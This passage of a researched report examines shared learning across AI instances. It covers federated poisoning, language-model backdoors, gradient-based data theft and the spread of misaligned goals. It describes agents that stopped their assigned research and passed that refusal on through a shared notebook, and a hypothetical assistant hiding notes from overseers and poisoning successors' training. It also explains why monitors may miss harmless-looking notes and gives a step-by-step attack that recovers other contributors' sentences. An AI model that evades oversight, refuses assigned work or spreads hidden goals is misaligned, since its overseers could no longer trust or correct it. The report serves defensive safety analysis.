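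Their evidence for clipping is stronger. Clipping kept the loss below one point on all three datasets, even when 1% of contributors were malicious. The more elaborate rules did no better at realistic levels and took much longer to compute. When attacks by 0.1% of contributors continued for 5,000 rounds, accuracy fell by less than 5% with clipping and did not fall at all with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Limiting how many examples each contributor could use was enough to protect against data poisoning.

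### Where the two readings part

The two groups tested different attacks and measured different kinds of damage.

| | Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Shejwalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's aim | A hidden behaviour on chosen inputs | Lower accuracy on all inputs |
| Measure of damage | How often the hidden behaviour appears | Loss of overall accuracy |
| Malicious share | From one participant in a single round to 5% or more of a round | At most 0.1% in the settings they call realistic |
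| Limit on updates in the main result | None | Clipping or another robust rule |

The disagreement about numbers is smaller than it looks, because eight participants in 80,000 is 0.01%, the level Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning. At that level, plain averaging let a hidden behaviour through about half the time, so the choice between a plain average and a limited one matters more here than the assumed number of attackers.

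With clipping, the two sets of results are consistent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed about 50 malicious participants in a round of 1,000, and an attacker with 0.01% of the pool would almost never have more than one. But they measured this attack after a single round, so their result doesn't show what a small group could achieve over thousands of rounds with a backdoor that honest data never contradict. Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test backdoors, so their results don't show this either. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a backdoor because a backdoor can leave it unchanged.

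Shejwalkar and colleagues also record the best accuracy a model reaches at any point in training, so a model that an attack ruins in round 900 keeps its score from round 899. This measure is fair for a system like Gboard's, where engineers test a candidate model and can return to an earlier version, but it would hide the damage in a system that adopts every round automatically.

One proposed reason untargeted attacks are weak is that each round includes few contributors. If 0.01% of the pool is malicious and a round has 50 participants, only about one round in 200 includes a malicious one. Google's older keyboard system used 6,500 phones per round for some models, so about 48% of those rounds would include one. Attackers appearing that often would do much more damage under plain averaging. With clipping, a larger round also dilutes each attacker's contribution more, so round size matters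 less.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely among organisations such as banks or hospitals, because contracts bind them and professionals maintain their systems. They did not test this claim, but they did test data poisoning by a small share of the organisations' customers and found that it had no effect. However, if one of five hospitals were compromised, 20% of the contributors would be malicious, a share that would be implausible among a billion phones. Defending such a small pool depends mostly on preventing break-ins.

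### Malicious contributors to a language model

Recent work on language models uses pools of about this size. In 2024 Rui Ye and colleagues showed that malicious contributors could weaken a language model's safety behaviour during federated *instruction tuning*, which trains a model on example requests and good answers. Tao, Tian and colleagues reused this set-up in *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) with two newer models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion).

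The pool had ten contributors with 500 examples each, and three contributors took part in each of 100 rounds. Honest contributors trained low-rank adapters on ordinary conversations, while malicious ones used harmful answers. Tao and colleagues then sent the shared model harmful requests and had another language model judge whether its replies were safe. They also scored the shared model's usefulness on ordinary requests out of 10. These are the results for Llama with one pair of datasets.

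| Malicious contributors out of ten | Replies judged safe | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.8% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 20.8% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 14.8% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 7.3% | 3.3 |
| 5 | 7.7% | 3.3 |

Two malicious contributors did most of the damage, and usefulness didn't fall. With a different set of ordinary conversations, two malicious contributors reduced the share of responses judged safe from 53.9% to 10.6%. Qwen showed the same trend. A stricter or looser judge would change these figures. Under a simpler test that looked for certain phrases, the first fall was from 90.8% to 60.8%.

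Seven older defences barely helped. With three malicious contributors, the best of them raised the safe share in the table's setting from 14.8% to 20.6%, and with the other conversations none did better than plain averaging. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the structure of adapter updates, since those from honest contributors may not form the tight cluster that these defences rely on.

The small size of the rounds is another possible explanation. When the server picks three contributors at random from a pool with three malicious ones, at least two of the three are malicious in 18% of rounds, and the attackers can then control the median. Krum has a more basic problem, because with three updates and one expected attacker, its formula compares each update with zero neighbours. The experiment shows that the defences fail in very small rounds, but not how they would perform with hundreds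 of contributors per round.

Safe-FedLLM, the defence that Tao and colleagues propose, looks for malicious updates directly. Before federated training begins, it trains a simple classifier on labelled examples of good and bad adapter updates. During training, it gives less weight to contributors whose updates resemble the bad ones. The classifier becomes less reliable over time because the adapters change as the shared model learns. To avoid this, the strongest version has each contributor train a second adapter from a fixed starting point and checks that adapter instead. This version kept 77.1% of replies safe with three malicious contributors and 75.4% with five. Training took five minutes longer than the usual 2 hours 35 minutes and needed twice the memory.

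These results probably overstate how well the defence would work against a determined attacker. Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on the same collections of harmful text that the attackers used, though on different examples. Contributors also train the second adapter on their own machines, so the defence depends on attackers running that step honestly. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier doesn't transfer well between base models and that everyone has to start from the same random values. The server must also see each contributor's update, which secure aggregation would prevent.

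Filtering out bad contributors doesn't help if harmful examples are scattered through everyone's data. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses this case, in which honest contributors have unknowingly collected some poisoned text. It argues that a contributor may not be able to recognise these examples from its own data alone, so it uses the server to coordinate the search across the pool.

### When the number matters more than the share

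Every limit discussed so far becomes more protective as the malicious share falls, but in October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that even a small share can plant a backdoor. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the training text. The number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant across model sizes. About 250 were enough for every model, even though the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the share needed was much lower for the largest model.

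A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contradict a backdoor. If a strange phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, the rest of the training data, however large, has no examples that would correct what the model learned about that phrase. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw something similar in federated learning, where backdoors with unusual triggers lasted longest.

The backdoor in these experiments was fairly harmless, since it made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in its input. The researchers did not establish whether a constant number of poisoned examples would also suffice for much larger models or more dangerous behaviour. They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, which is closer to what most pooled systems do.

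The result applies most directly to systems that pool recorded experience and train on it centrally, such as a coding assistant that learns from its users' sessions. Adding a million honest users to such a system might not protect it from a few hundred poisoned records. Even 0.01% of users is not a negligible share, because 0.01% of a billion users is 100,000 people.

The October result carries over less directly to federated averaging. Central training also averages over many examples at each step, so dilution alone doesn't explain why a federated model would be safer. But a federated server can clip each contributor's whole update and add noise, whereas the October experiments had no such limit on the source of a document. Those experiments did not involve federated training, so they can't show how many malicious contributors would be needed to overcome clipping and noise, or whether that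 number would also stay constant as the pool grew.

Limiting how many documents each contributor can supply still makes the attack harder in either kind of system. If a store accepts everything, one person could supply 250 documents. If it took at most three from each contributor, the attacker would need at least 84 contributors, and the operator's ability to detect fake accounts would matter as much as the training method.

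## Can goals or values spread between instances through shared learning?

Poisoning starts with a person who wants to change the model. An unwanted goal could also arise on its own in one instance during an unusual task, then spread to the other instances through whatever they share. Researchers have observed several of these steps separately, but no published case shows a dangerous goal going through all of them.

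In this section, a model has a *goal* if it acts to bring about the same outcome across many situations. A goal is *misaligned* if the model's developers and users did not intend it and would object to it. Neither term implies that the model has feelings.

### From one instance to the rest

Alex Mallen sets out the argument in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if those systems are working against their developers. He calls the spread *memetic* because it resembles the way ideas pass between people. One instance writes something down, others read it, and some of them act on it.

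Mallen gives the example of an assistant that sometimes objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually its response is trivial, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, to make later instances more inclined to improve that treatment. It keeps this secret because it expects the developer to reject the idea as too expensive. Over time, the concern could become strong enough for the instances to seek power over the developer, for example by secretly poisoning the training data of future models. He acknowledges that the assistant's motives might be justifiable.

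The argument has six steps, and the evidence for them varies.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Instances share a memory that outlasts a single task | Observed for text, plausible for memories that people can't read |
| An instance occasionally takes up an unwanted goal that release tests missed | Observed for harmful behaviour, plausible for long-term goals |
| If the goal calls for long-term influence, the instance tries to affect what later instances learn | Plausible |
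| Later instances take up the goal from the shared material | Observed for minor traits, untested for dangerous goals |
| Goals of this kind become more common than others because they promote their own spread | Untested |
| Most instances end up pursuing the goal consistently | Untested |

Release tests have missed serious problems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated incidents in which its models attacked real websites during cybersecurity tests, and concluded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe. However, the incidents involved harmful behaviour during a task, which is not the same as a lasting goal.

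The third step has some indirect support. Adele Lopez has documented chatbot personas that persuaded users to bring them back in new conversations and to post text online that would help others do the same. The instances had no shared memory, and users carried the text between conversations. But the personas that spread were ones that asked people to spread them, as Mallen's argument would predict.

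A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose an affected instance leaves a note about its goal with probability $w$, that $r$ later instances read the note before somebody removes it, and that a fraction $a$ of them adopt the goal. Each case then leads to

$$R=w\,r\,a$$

new cases on average. Take $r=100$ and $a=0.05$. If an ordinary bad habit gets into a note by accident 1% of the time, $R$ is 0.05 and the habit dies out. If a goal that calls for influence leads the instance to write a note half the time, $R$ is 2.5, and one case leads to about 98 new ones in the fifth generation. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured $w$ or $a$ for a dangerous goal. They show that a goal can spread because it makes instances more likely to write notes, even if the notes are no more persuasive.

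Some forms of live training give an instance much less opportunity to pass its goals on to later instances. When a developer trains on users' reactions, as Cursor does, those reactions determine which behaviour becomes more common, and the instance can't simply choose a message for its successors. Mallen thinks an instance would already have to be manipulating its own training to spread its goals this way, and perhaps coordinating with other instances. Spreading goals is much easier when the developer trains directly on what instances write.

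### A refusal that spread through a notebook

A group of research agents has already passed on a disposition through a shared notebook. They were asked to find new ways to elicit misbehaviour from models. One agent noted that this seemed to amount to optimising datasets to evade safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but stopped looking for new techniques and refined existing ones instead. It recorded this decision in the notebook.

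Later agents did the same. The automated scores still looked normal, and somebody discovered the problem only after three days, when they noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook. By then, several agents had abandoned the original objective.

This is good evidence for the fourth step, at least for a mild disposition that a model might readily accept. It is weaker evidence for the third, because the first agent may only have been keeping a record of its work. The agents showed no sign of seeking influence, but they changed one another's behaviour while their parameters stayed the same, and the people in charge had not intended this.

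### Bounded and unbounded, readable and opaque

How far a goal could spread unnoticed depends on the kind of update that instances share. An update is *bounded* if it can move the system only a limited distance from the version that developers tested, and *unbounded* if repeated learning can take the system arbitrarily far. An update is *readable* if a person can tell by looking at it what the system has learned, and *opaque* if not. Both properties are matters of degree, and better tools could make some parameter changes more readable.

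| | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | A one-page file of notes that every instance loads | A small adapter with a limit on its size, which developers discard every month |
| Unbounded | A library of notes that keeps growing | Repeated training of all the parameters |

Updates that are both opaque and unbounded are the most worrying. People couldn't find a new goal by reading a file, and they would have trouble noticing when it passed from one instance to another. They could still go back to the version they tested, but they would lose everything useful the system had learned since.

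If instances share parameter updates, a goal can also reach instances that never read anything about it. Suppose an agent's work rewards it for billing more hours, and training makes it slightly less honest about its time. It might later reason from that habit to a broader aim, such as keeping clients dependent on the agent. A model without memory would lose that conclusion when the conversation ended, but with shared memory or training, other instances could inherit it.

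A disadvantage of readable text is that it is easy to copy. If everything an agent has learned fits in a few files, the agent or someone else could copy its personality and goals to another system without stealing the model's parameters.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

People who can read the shared material may still not recognise what a model might learn from it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one model picks up another's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

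Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They removed every reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student never received the instruction. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

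The table gives results for a Qwen student model that was trained with rank-32 low-rank adapters and whose teacher had a preference for wolves. The student's standing instructions identified it as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Standing instructions in training | Standing instructions in the test | Answers containing "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| No training on numbers | | 8.9% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
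| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

The effect was strong when the instructions matched and mostly disappeared when they didn't. It also depended on the adapter's rank. With Qwen's usual instructions, the share of answers containing "wolf" was 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of an adapter, the effect vanished. Some animals transferred best at other ranks, dolphins did not transfer at all, and Llama 3.1 showed no effect. The measurements are a little rough because they count only answers that contain the animal's exact name and miss similar ones, such as "wolverine" for a wolf.

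Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of adapter training and an unreliable way to transmit behaviour, but the conditions it depends on could be normal in a pooled system. Federated training of language models often uses low-rank adapters, and a company usually gives all instances of an assistant the same standing instructions. Cloud and colleagues also found more consistent effects with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public, so adapters may not explain every case.

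### Why copies are a special case

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why a common base might matter. Let the student have parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number lists change with its parameters. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters change by about $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and $\Delta$ is

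$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta)=\eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0 .$$

To a first approximation, the student can't move against the direction that gave the teacher its trait, and it usually moves partly along that direction, whatever the examples are about. The argument fails if the two models have different bases, because $\Delta$ then no longer describes a small change from the student's own parameters.

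The calculation doesn't show whether the movement is large enough to change the student's behaviour. It also doesn't fit the wolf experiment exactly, because that teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change in its parameters.

Instances running the same release have identical parameters, so they automatically meet the condition of a common base. But the experiment differs from a federation in three important ways. First, all the student's examples came from one teacher with the trait. In a pool of 1,000 equal contributors with only one affected instance, ten of the 10,000 examples would come from that instance, and the rest would pull the model towards ordinary behaviour. Second, the student never went on to teach others. Third, the trait was a fondness for wolves, which gives a model no reason to influence other models or people.

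### What developers report about spread

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that spread after release is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future. If a hostile goal appears only in use, the model doesn't have to hide it throughout testing, as a model that was hostile from the start would. Redwood still considers the danger quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at long-term planning and at acting reliably without anyone noticing.

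Its main example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood describes this as an odd trait that spread as instances encountered it online. The case shows that public text can carry a persona between instances, but the account doesn't separate this effect from other possible causes, such as users' requests or changes to Grok's instructions. It also doesn't show that any instance was trying to spread the persona.

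Redwood then examined companies' reports on particular models. It found no discussion of spread during deployment in the reports on Gemini 3.1 (Google DeepMind), Grok 4.1 (xAI), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) or Muse Spark (Meta), although it credits Meta with a better overall assessment of the risk of losing control. It names Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview as the exception. Anthropic had already included a section with the same title in two earlier publications, its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its February 2026 *Risk Report*.

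In the Mythos report, published in April 2026, Anthropic considers an instance that picks up a misaligned goal while writing code and tries to pass that goal to other instances. It could change shared code, send internal messages or ask users to post something online. Automated monitors or employees see much of the text in these channels. Anthropic thinks that if a large amount of unusual information reached hundreds of instances over several days, someone would probably find it. It also expects the first attempts to fail in ways that people could detect.

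The argument is reasonable for messages that look suspicious. If each of 300 notes has an independent 1% chance of being noticed, the chance that none are noticed is about 5%. But if the notes look harmless, each may have almost no chance of being noticed, and having more of them helps much less. Anthropic acknowledges that text could carry information people can't interpret, but considers the risk low because recent models struggle to invent codes that monitors can't break. Subliminal learning, however, doesn't require a model to invent a code. Redwood raises a similar concern, but expects that any serious misbehaviour that resulted would be noticeable.

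The notebook incident partly fits Anthropic's expectation, since a person found the problem within days, but this happened because the work had slowed down, not because anyone recognised the note as dangerous when it appeared. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives a further reason to doubt the expectation. In one evaluation, Claude models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and Anthropic noticed only during a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. That happened in testing, not in the coding work that the April report describes, but it shows that records can exist for some time before anyone examines them properly.

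Redwood also criticized Anthropic for discussing spread between instances in one section but leaving it out of its overall assessment of alignment. That assessment relies largely on how the model behaved in training, testing and early internal use, so it provides little evidence about whether the model's motives would stay the same. Redwood recommended adding such spread to the list of ways serious harm could occur.

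Anthropic's next risk report came out in August. According to thezvi, it lists eight such pathways, and spread between instances is not one of them. The two closest are a model poisoning its successors' training data and a hidden deployment that keeps running inside the company. The list of topics also includes agents refusing to look for innovative misalignment techniques, which probably refers to the notebook incident.

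The August report rates the risk from misaligned models as low. thezvi accepts that rating for now but sees little evidence on misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, where Mallen's process would begin. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also quotes Anthropic as less confident than before in its assessment of what its newest model can do, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models' abilities.

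### Can averaging stop a rare goal?

Averaging dilutes a parameter change that favours some goal, just as it dilutes one contributor's mistake. This protects well against the goal spreading when it is rare among contributors and they affect one another only through the average.

Averaging does not protect a shared notebook, where one instance can spread a goal to hundreds of others that read what it wrote. Averaging also fails when the same circumstances produce the goal in many instances at once. For example, Redwood Research suggests that a model might pursue unusually ambitious strategies only when it has an ambitious real-world task. If a company gave all its instances such a task, their updates could push the model in the same direction.

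### Can developers choose safer kinds of updates?

Developers can keep shared memory in text and limit how much it affects the system. In the simple model above, suppose they delete notes soon enough that only 30 instances read each one instead of 100. $R$ then falls from 2.5 to 0.75, and one original case leads to an average of four cases in total, including itself. Giving each group of instances its own notebook would also limit how far a goal could spread.

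Mallen points out that developers nearly always have a safe state to return to, because the model was not seriously misaligned when they released it. But resetting the model to that state removes useful lessons along with harmful ones, and a harmful goal may come back if the task that produced it hasn't changed. A reset also doesn't remove anything that instances wrote elsewhere, such as comments in shared code.

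Limiting the length of a shared note doesn't necessarily limit its effect. In the wolf experiment, removing one short standing instruction cut the share of wolf answers from about 50% to 13%, so a sentence or two of context can greatly change how often a learned behaviour appears. A short note might do the same for a more serious behaviour, though the experiment didn't test this.

If opaque memories or parameter updates work much better than written notes, companies will be under pressure to use them, especially once competitors or open-source developers do. The difficult cases may be research projects inside AI companies, where lasting changes to a model's parameters could be most valuable and the model may have access to its successors' training.

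### Can developers repeat character training?

*Character training* teaches a model stable dispositions, such as honesty and respect for its users' instructions. A developer could repeat it before every release, so that the most recent influence on the model is always deliberate. The experiments on successive fine-tuning described earlier suggest that repeated safety training can preserve much of a model's original behaviour, though some forms of it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Anthropic reports that the biased reasoning involved in one of its cybersecurity incidents has become less common across its released models, and hypothesises that newer training environments caused the improvement.

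Character training can correct a goal only if it covers situations in which the goal affects behaviour. A goal that appears only in one unusual kind of task could survive training on ordinary conversations, and an audit of such conversations could miss it.

Retraining also changes only the model, so if the instances keep their old notebook, the retrained model will read the same notes as its predecessor. It may reject them if retraining has given it a sounder character, which would lower the fraction $a$ that adopts the goal. Developers could measure this before release by giving both versions the old notebook and comparing what they do.

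## How can a shared update be checked, approved and withdrawn?

The release decision is the last chance to stop a shared error, a successful attack or an unwanted goal before it reaches every instance. Suppose 50 hospitals share a model that predicts kidney injury. Each hospital runs it on 100 patients a day, and the coordinator has just trained a candidate to replace the current version.

### From contributions to a full release

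Checking starts before aggregation, when the server can reject a contribution that has the wrong format, contains invalid numbers or comes from an outdated version of the model, and can shrink one that is too large. The robust rules described earlier are stricter, which somewhat disadvantages hospitals with unusual patients. These checks catch broken software and crude attacks, but if a software supplier has switched two diagnosis codes at every hospital, the 50 updates will look normal.

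Engineers then test the candidate on two sets of patients. The first set stays the same for every release, so they can compare the candidate with the original model and detect small losses that accumulate across releases. The second is a fresh set of recent patients who were not in the training data, which shows how the candidate performs under current practice.

A fixed test set becomes less reliable as engineers test more candidate updates on it. Suppose a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If engineers try 20 bad candidates, and each result is independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. They therefore need to reserve some test cases for the final decision.

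The next step is to check results by subgroup, but testing many subgroups can produce false alarms. If the coordinator tests each of the 50 hospitals separately with a 5% false-alarm rate, a model that hasn't changed will set off 2.5 alarms per release on average. One solution is to name the most important groups in advance, set a limit for each, and treat any other difference as a reason to test again on new patients.

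The candidate can then run silently at every hospital. It makes predictions for real patients, but doctors see only the old model's predictions, so the candidate's mistakes harm nobody. A silent trial can't show how doctors will react to the new warnings. It is also of little use for a chatbot or a code editor, where much depends on how people respond.

The staged rollout comes next. The coordinator picks five hospitals at random, because volunteers are likely to be unusually large or keen, and gives them the candidate. If the results are good, the other 45 receive it too.

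Gboard's releases go through much of this sequence. OpenAI's GPT-4o update also went through much of it, but none of its release tests measured flattery. Each stage can stop only the faults that somebody looks for. The coordinator should therefore write down, before the rollout, what it will measure and which results will trigger a withdrawal.

Monitoring continues after the full release, and the monitors need checking too. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor tuned to an earlier version of a system may miss new kinds of failure or raise false alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle.

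### How many uses reveal a rare failure?

If a failure happens with probability $p$ on each use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ uses is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac3p .$$

A failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 uses to find. The table shows how long that would take in the hospital network.

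| Failure rate | Uses needed | Time at five hospitals | Time at all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 days | 14 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 60 days | 6 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 600 days | 60 days |

If the coordinator required the first stage to catch one-in-10,000 failures, it could release only about six updates a year. A silent trial at all 50 hospitals would collect the same number of predictions in six days, but it would miss failures that depend on how doctors react to the predictions.

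Popular software accumulates uses much faster. A first stage that received 1% of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests would reach 30,000 uses in about 11 minutes. The test would therefore fit between updates released every two hours, but it would catch only failures that show immediately. If a programmer takes a week to discover a bug in a suggestion, a two-hour test will miss it however many uses it includes.

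A larger first stage reveals rare failures sooner but does more damage when the fault is common. If the candidate is wrong about one patient in ten, and staff take a day to notice and withdraw it, five hospitals would get 50 wrong predictions and all 50 hospitals would get 500. It makes sense to start small, look for common faults and then expand. In this network, six days at five hospitals would probably reveal a one-in-1,000 failure, but rarer ones might not appear until the wider release. The coordinator must therefore stay ready to withdraw the model even after every hospital has it.

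In practice, 30,000 uses is a minimum. If doctors report only one failure in 20, the number rises to 600,000. If the failure occurs only in a group that makes up 2% of patients, and affects one in 10,000 of them, the network needs about 1.5 million uses. Repeated uses by the same people may add little, because a fault that always affects the same one person in 10,000 takes 30,000 people to find. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase may never appear in ordinary use.

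A failure after an update also doesn't prove that the update caused it, because the old model fails sometimes too. Engineers need about 235,000 uses of each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 from 1 in 10,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

### Why systems hide contributions

Screening works best when the coordinator can inspect each contribution, but anyone who can inspect a contribution may be able to recover the data behind it. *MineGrad* (2026) simulates 100 users who fine-tune a text classifier with low-rank adapters and send their gradients to a server. The server reconstructs the users' text almost perfectly, even from adapters of rank 4. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) also reports recovering text from several kinds of fine-tuning that train only a small part of a language model. *TIGER* (2026) notes that such attacks still perform poorly on modern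 language models, but that their failures may lead people to underestimate the real risk.

Secure aggregation stops the server from seeing individual updates, but an attack published in November 2026 needs only the combined one. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, show how one contributor can recover other contributors' sentences while following all the rules of training:

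1. The attacker compares the shared model before and after a round to calculate the average gradient, then subtracts its own share.
2. It finds which words the others used, in many models from the non-zero gradients that McMahan and colleagues described.
3. It builds possible sentences from these words, one word at a time, and keeps those that fit the gradient and read fluently.
4. It calculates the gradient that each sentence would have produced and accepts the sentence if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent strength.
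5. It subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the search.

In one test, four other contributors each trained on 32 short extracts from film reviews. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 extracts exactly on its first pass and 100 after seven more passes. It also recovered all 32 short extracts from emails. The paper's abstract reports results for larger updates, which cover up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension (the number of values it uses to represent each token). The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from these updates, while earlier attacks recovered none.

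The attack gets weaker as the pool grows. With 512 sentences in the combined update, it recovered just over 40% of them, and with much larger updates it recovered almost none. A few hospitals fine-tuning a language model together are therefore at much greater risk than thousands of phones training a keyboard model. The attack works best on models with a particular arrangement of layers, such as Pythia and GPT-J. The abstract gives the attack's precision as 100%, meaning every sentence it accepts is real, but on longer extracts from emails precision fell to 80% and then to 67%.

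Clipping the gradients made no difference to the attack. Adding random noise stopped it at every level Shrikanth and colleagues tested, although noise did not stop Suliman and Leith's earlier attack on Gboard. A small network that relies on secure aggregation alone leaves its members' text exposed to one another, so it also needs differential privacy.

### Proving that a hidden contribution is within limits

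Secure aggregation also weakens the defence against poisoning. The server receives only the total of the phones' updates, so each phone has to clip its own update. A malicious phone can skip this step and send an update 1,000 times too large. The total would look strange, but there would be no way to trace it to a particular phone.

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a contributor prove a fact about a hidden number without revealing the number. Suppose a contribution must be a whole number from 0 to 7. The contributor writes it as three binary digits and locks each digit in a cryptographic commitment, which hides the digit and prevents any later change. It then proves that each digit $b$ satisfies

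$$b(b-1)=0 .$$

The proof shows the server that each of the three binary digits is 0 or 1. Three such digits can't represent a number above 7, so the server knows the number is within the limit but learns nothing else about it. Similar proofs can limit the sum of the squares of all the numbers in an update, which limits the update's length.

Prio, which Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh proposed in 2017, applies checks of this kind to data that each contributor splits between several servers. No single server can read a contribution, but the servers can jointly confirm that it is valid. Privacy depends on at least one server keeping its part from the others.

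If these proofs checked every binary digit separately, an update with ten million parameters of 16 digits each would need 160 million checks, so practical systems need more compact methods to reduce the computation. The proofs show only that the update is small enough. An update containing a backdoor can still be within the limit, as can an honest hospital's update based on the wrong diagnosis codes.

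### Letting trusted hardware do the inspection

Google's 2026 system addresses the same conflict differently, by running the training program inside trusted hardware. A phone can no longer skip the clipping or write its own update, but a malicious user can still upload made-up typing data.

Outside auditors can check this program without owning a participating phone. They can read it in the public log, build the surrounding software from its public source code and compare the result with the logged version. Because the log is public, Google can't show different programs to different phones without risking discovery. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that in the old system, a determined phone owner could inspect the software on the phone but couldn't verify what ran on the server.

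Auditors can't check everything. The program can load settings that Google keeps private, although auditors can see how it uses them. Cheu and colleagues describe the deletion of old data as a best effort that outsiders can't verify. They also assume that the chip maker and the operator don't collude.

Their paper shows how correct code can leak a secret when some of the inputs are fake. Suppose a system reports the 83rd-percentile value for the number of groups people belong to. Alice belongs either to one group or to two, and the second is embarrassing. An attacker mixes her record with 82 fake people who belong to one group and 17 who belong to two. The 83rd value in the sorted list is then Alice's, so the published result reveals her secret. The system prevents this by calculating the percentile with differential privacy.

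Trusted hardware also can't reliably keep a record of what it has already done. Google's limit on where a program can resume after a crash works only if the operator can't restart the hardware from an older saved state. The key service therefore keeps its record of each program's progress in the memory of several machines, alongside the decryption keys, so wiping the record also destroys the keys.

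Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, object that this kind of cluster can lose everything if most of its machines crash, and that its software is large and hard to verify. In their design, one trusted machine saves its state to outside storage, and in every round, randomly chosen contributors check that the server hasn't gone back to an older state. If an attacker controls a tenth of a large pool of contributors, the chance that all eight chosen in a round are accomplices is $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million, which is the kind of failure rate they aim for.

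### Which code ran, and whether the result is safe

All these methods can establish how the system made an update, but not whether the update is safe. If the training program stripped accents, as in the earlier example, auditors could confirm that the hardware had run exactly that program, and every phone would still get the error. The reward that made GPT-4o flatter people would have had the same effect inside trusted hardware. An auditor might spot such a fault by reading the code, but a bad reward can look sensible until somebody tests the model.

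Trusted hardware can make the tests more credible. Google's system can run evaluation programs as well as training programs, so it could show that a particular test ran on a particular model. It could also compare results for different groups of users without letting engineers read anyone's data.

Differential privacy limits how often engineers can test updates on private cases. Suppose they want to count a model's errors on 50 patients from a small group, and the program adds noise to the count. At $\varepsilon=1$, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 patients, which is tolerable. If the engineers use the same 50 patients to test 50 updates in a year, and the total $\varepsilon$ for the year must not exceed 1, the simplest accounting allows each test an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 71 patients, more than the size of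 the group. More careful accounting can reduce the noise, but engineers can still reuse private test cases only a limited number of times, and results for small groups become useless first.

A coordinator could avoid this by recruiting people who agree to let engineers see their test data. People could then open and discuss the test records while the training data stayed hidden.

### Going back to an earlier version

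The quickest way to withdraw a bad update is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The coordinator has already tested that version and can restore it without first finding out what went wrong.

Restoring an old version also discards everything the model has learned since. Suppose one hospital starts sending corrupted records in round 200, and staff notice in round 1,000. If they restore the model from round 199, they lose about 800 rounds of learning from the other 49 hospitals. The old model may lack corrections that the hospitals now depend on.

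The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more updates a rollback has to undo. If a coordinator keeps only the last three versions, all of them may contain the fault. Keeping one older version from each month as well takes little storage and gives staff more versions to return to. Staff also need to test the withdrawal procedure before an emergency, because an instance that has been offline may still have the bad version when it reconnects.

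### Removing one contributor's influence

The other remedy, *federated unlearning*, is meant to remove a contributor's influence while keeping what the model learned from the others. A hospital might ask for this when it withdraws its data, or the coordinator might do it after finding an attacker.

The surest way to remove one contributor's influence from a shared model is to retrain the model from the beginning without that contributor. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) treats retraining as the gold standard. Retraining is slow, however, and the other contributors have to take part again with the data they had at the time.

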